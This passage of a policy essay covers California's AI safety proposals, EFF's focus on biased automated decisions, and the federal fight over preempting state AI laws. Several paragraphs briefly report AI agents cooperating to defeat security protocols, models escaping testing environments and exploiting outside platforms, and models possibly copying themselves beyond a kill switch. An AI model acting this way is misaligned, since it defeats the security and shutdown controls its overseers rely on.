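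Newsom had rejected some of these ideas two years earlier. S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced models, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. The Governor of California (2024) vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was being used for something risky. He made much the same objection to S.B. 7 a year later. In between, he signed S.B. 53, a less demanding law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

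A kill switch may be the hardest of the four proposals to carry out. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reported for the public broadcaster KPBS that it might not be technically feasible. A company can shut down a model on its own computers but not copies that other people have downloaded or stolen, and a model able to break into outside systems might copy itself there. Shutting down every instance of a popular model would also disrupt the businesses that rely on it.

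The agencies went further than the order had asked. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes their recommendations, which would let the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

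Most of these proposals would need new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on them after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Rob Reich of Stanford, one of the report's expert advisers, said that the cafeteria at a leading AI company gets more oversight than its models do.

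### Present harms and catastrophic risks

On the day Newsom signed the order, Tsukayama and three EFF colleagues welcomed it as a chance for California to lead "a much-needed dialogue" about the public's anxieties (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026, *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*). But they wrote that the most immediate problems with AI "are not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" and are already happening. Their first example was biased automated decisions about employment.

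They were right that biased decisions are causing harm now, but "sci-fi" poorly described the events behind the order. The State of California had cited AI agents that sometimes worked together to defeat security protocols. By November the Governor of California could point to dozens of recent cases of models escaping testing environments and exploiting weaknesses in outside platforms. None of this required a superintelligence, and the agents attacked real organizations.

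In the same announcement, California Governor Gavin Newsom warned that the risk of catastrophe would grow as AI became more powerful unless the government strengthened its oversight. His warning is about the future, which fits EFF's view that other harms are more immediate, but it is also the best reason to act on severe risks before they cause a disaster. Regulation also takes time to set up. Even with Newsom's order to hurry, California will not have a registry of AI auditors until the end of 2027. And while an employer can rehire a worker it wrongly dismissed and pay the lost wages, no remedy would undo an epidemic that someone started with AI's help.

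The case for EFF's priorities is that present harms have identifiable victims and remedies known to work. iTutorGroup paid the applicants it had rejected. A rule requiring a person to review dismissals is easy to understand, and the state already has agencies that handle workers' complaints. By contrast, no one has shown that a kill switch would work against a model that had escaped its developer's control. Automated decisions also affect far more people today than escaped AI agents do, and many of those people cannot afford a lawyer. If legislators treat these problems as minor because something worse might happen later, people could keep losing jobs and homes to faulty software for years.

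That argument is strong against the kill switch but weaker against the rest of the order. Governments already use outside audits and incident reports to regulate aircraft and medicines. They could also help with EFF's own concerns, because the auditors in A.B. 1405's registry will check whether AI systems comply with state law, which forbids discrimination in hiring.

California did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm in 2026. McNerney wrote the No Robo Bosses Act and the law on independent verification organizations, and Newsom signed both. The ranking matters more for EFF, which has to choose its campaigns. It makes sense for EFF to concentrate on biased decisions because it has long experience with those issues, and unions, tenants and civil rights groups have reason to fight alongside it. That is a good way to divide the work among advocates, but it does not show that the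 state should put the severe risks second.

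## The fight over whether states may regulate AI

Congress could override many of these California rules. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and when federal law displaces state law, this is called federal preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute, and a court can also hold that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. Preemption threatens both the laws Tsukayama has helped to pass and the bills she is still working on.

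### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing such laws. The text covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, so California could still have passed S.B. 7, a workplace bill then before its Legislature, but could not have enforced it.

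EFF publicly opposed the moratorium the same week. Its main argument was that states would have to wait ten years even if Congress did nothing about AI in that time. The industry had changed so much in three years, EFF argued, that nobody could predict what problems the next ten would bring. EFF quoted an open letter from state lawmakers about the chances of a strong federal law on privacy or AI: "more power to them, but we all know this is unlikely."

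EFF said that it supports some state AI bills and opposes others, and it called Colorado's 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions about people "far from perfect". But it objected that banning all state AI laws would favor the companies, which were already lobbying to delay and weaken Colorado's.

The argument about time has held up well. Sixteen months later, Newsom's order on AI oversight responded to AI agents that had escaped from testing environments, a problem EFF's post did not mention. Under the moratorium, California could have studied that problem but not enforced new rules about it.

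In the Senate, supporters tried to save the proposal by narrowing it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, they renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted "generally applicable" laws and applied it only to states that accepted new money from a federal broadband program. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, its main Senate champion, voted for removal in the end.

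Tsukayama discussed the vote about a week later on a podcast transcribed in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (Lima-Strong, 2025). She summed up the moratorium as "we're going to override all your laws and replace it with nothing", and doubted that this approach would be popular again. She thought Congress would have to offer rules of its own, but probably not soon. She remembered people saying in 2010, the year she joined the Post, that a federal privacy law was definitely coming.

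She also argued that states learn from one another. One state tries an ambitious bill and finds out where the opposition is, and another adjusts its bill in response. The other guest, Scott Babwah Brennen, who publishes annual reports on state technology laws, gave an example. Legislators in New York wrote the RAISE Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, to avoid the objections that had stopped California's S.B. 1047. After the RAISE Act passed New York's Legislature, the legislator who wrote S.B. 1047 added some of the New York bill's provisions to S.B. 53, which became law.

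But companies can learn in the same way. Tsukayama said she would look out for bills that "sound good on paper" but leave many people unprotected because of their definitions and exemptions. She said industry-backed privacy bills had often changed business practices very little.

### The defense bill and the executive order

The idea of a moratorium returned within five months. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to a report on the moratorium by the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so adding a measure to it can help pass one that might fail alone. EFF opposed the plan, writing that it ignored ordinary Americans' concerns for the sake of "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". It said it would object equally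 to preemption in a separate bill or an executive order.

A draft of the executive order leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress considered the matter, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, and President Trump signed the order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

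An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has passed few laws on AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, concluded that the order "can't do much" to stop states from passing and enforcing AI safety laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

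But a lawsuit can influence a legislature even if no court rules on it. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based on notices, which EPIC said dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits were probably not the only reason. When Governor Jared Polis signed the original law, he asked legislators to revisit it, and Tsukayama said in July 2025 that it was under threat of rollback.

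### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption have a serious argument that differing state laws burden companies, especially small ones. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,009 AI bills across all 50 states in that year's sessions. A company that sells hiring software nationwide could have to write different notices for Colorado and California, test for bias by two methods and keep separate records to prove it. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a startup may simply avoid some states. In a report on preemption, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) noted that a single federal rule would in principle spare small firms much of that cost. EFF makes a similar point about small developers when it opposes A.B. 412, the copyright bill.

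Some of the people who write state laws agree. Thierer pointed out in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that Polis, a Democrat, had called on Congress to preempt laws like the one he had signed and had endorsed a moratorium. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, told a House subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could keep Americans from benefiting fully from AI. He also warned that the country might lose its lead to rivals marshaling their own laws and resources.

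Frazier's word "unneighborly" points to a democratic objection, that one state's AI law can affect people who have no vote there. An AI model is the same product in every state, so a developer may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, dispute Thierer's prediction that California and New York would now "take the lead in shaping national AI policy". But privacy advocates often hope for this effect, as with California's rule on browser opt-out signals, which stands to benefit consumers in other states who cannot vote in California.

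The number of bills is the weakest part of the case, because most bills fail. Brennen said in July 2025 that only a couple of dozen of the more than 1,000 bills introduced that year had passed. The Brennan Center found that most key state AI laws passed since 2019 regulate people who abuse the technology and place few meaningful restraints on developers. This finding weakens the claim that developers were struggling under a patchwork of laws in 2025, but it is less reassuring now that California has passed several laws aimed at developers.

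Republican states also pass these laws, not just large Democratic ones. Tennessee restricts the use of artists' likenesses without their permission. Brennen thought this law was probably one of the main reasons the moratorium failed, because Senator Marsha Blackburn did not want Congress to override it. He also found that Republican states were still interested in rules on deepfakes and government use of AI.

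Opponents of preemption also propose a federal minimum that states may exceed. The Tech Policy Press essay *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Shortsighted and Ill-Conceived* calls for a strong federal "floor" that leaves states free to experiment. This would help people in states that have no AI laws, and it would simplify compliance for companies if some states decided that the federal rule was enough. But companies would still have to follow each stricter state law. Even a well-written federal law therefore cannot fully secure both lower costs for companies and the freedom of states to respond to new problems.

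### EFF's earlier stand on privacy

Long before the moratorium, EFF had argued that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. In 2022 it objected to the American Data Privacy Protection Act, a bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws. EFF pointed to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which lets states add stronger protections. The 2022 bill would have let Illinois keep its law on biometric data but barred every other state from passing the same one. EFF also noted that Congress's last comparable chance to pass a privacy law had come in 2011, before the Apple Watch, TikTok or Zoom.

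In June 2024, Tsukayama and McKinney (2024) wrote in *EFF Opposes the American Privacy Rights Act* that federal privacy laws "should not roll back state privacy protections". The bill would have replaced California's data broker law, the Delete Act, with weaker rules. It would have barred people from having an authorized agent make requests for them, and it lacked the state law's fixed fines and strong audit requirements. EFF also signed a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union asking Congress to set a national baseline, "and not a ceiling". Many signatories took no position on the bill as a whole (EFF, 2024), but EFF opposed it outright.

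EFF took the same position in 2026 on the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican privacy bill. This time Mario Trujillo made the argument, warning in *The SECURE Data Act is Not a Serious Piece of Privacy Legislation* (2026) that the bill could preempt all 50 states' data breach laws. California's privacy agency also opposed it, telling Congress that the bill would cancel existing rights under the CCPA and the Delete Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026).

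On both privacy and AI, EFF accepts federal rules but opposes federal limits on stronger state ones. It opposed such limits even when Congress offered something in return, as in the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills, so it didn't adopt this position just to oppose an AI moratorium that offered nothing. EFF also isn't defending states' powers for their own sake, since it has long supported Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws.

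At least five states had broad consumer privacy laws when EFF objected to the 2022 bill, and 21 had them by May 2026, according to EFF. That growth supports its view that states will act if Congress lets them. But EFF's consistency has also had a downside, because people in the 29 states without such laws still lack rights the 2022 bill would have given them. EFF can reply that a weak national law might have lasted for decades, which is plausible because Congress rarely legislates on privacy.

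### Congress in 2026

Tsukayama had predicted that Congress would have to offer rules of its own, and on June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would create a national framework for AI and preempt state laws on AI development for three years instead of ten, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers still feared losing their power to limit the technology's worst effects. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

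In July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with duties that vary by developer size. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas. They could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors, set rules for their own AI purchases and regulate businesses that use AI.

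This bill would probably still allow most of what Tsukayama has campaigned for. California's No Robo Bosses Act regulates employers that use AI, and the state's privacy laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. The bill would be a bigger obstacle to the audits and incident reports that Newsom wants to require of large developers. It could also block some rules for employers if a court read "developer" broadly, for example to include an employer that builds its own hiring software.

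Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to what she called "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones.

That is close to what EFF has asked for since 2022, but it raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. Supporters of a law that requires a chatbot to check its users' ages believe it protects children, while EFF believes it endangers everyone's privacy. Artists would probably also call A.B. 412 protective, but EFF would not. A broad federal floor could therefore preserve some of the state laws that EFF most dislikes.

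Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. That improves the chances of a federal minimum standard that states can add to. But Trump can veto it, and the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting California add its own rules. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would require a deal between the parties. Until they reach one, states can keep passing AI laws, though the Justice Department may challenge them in court.
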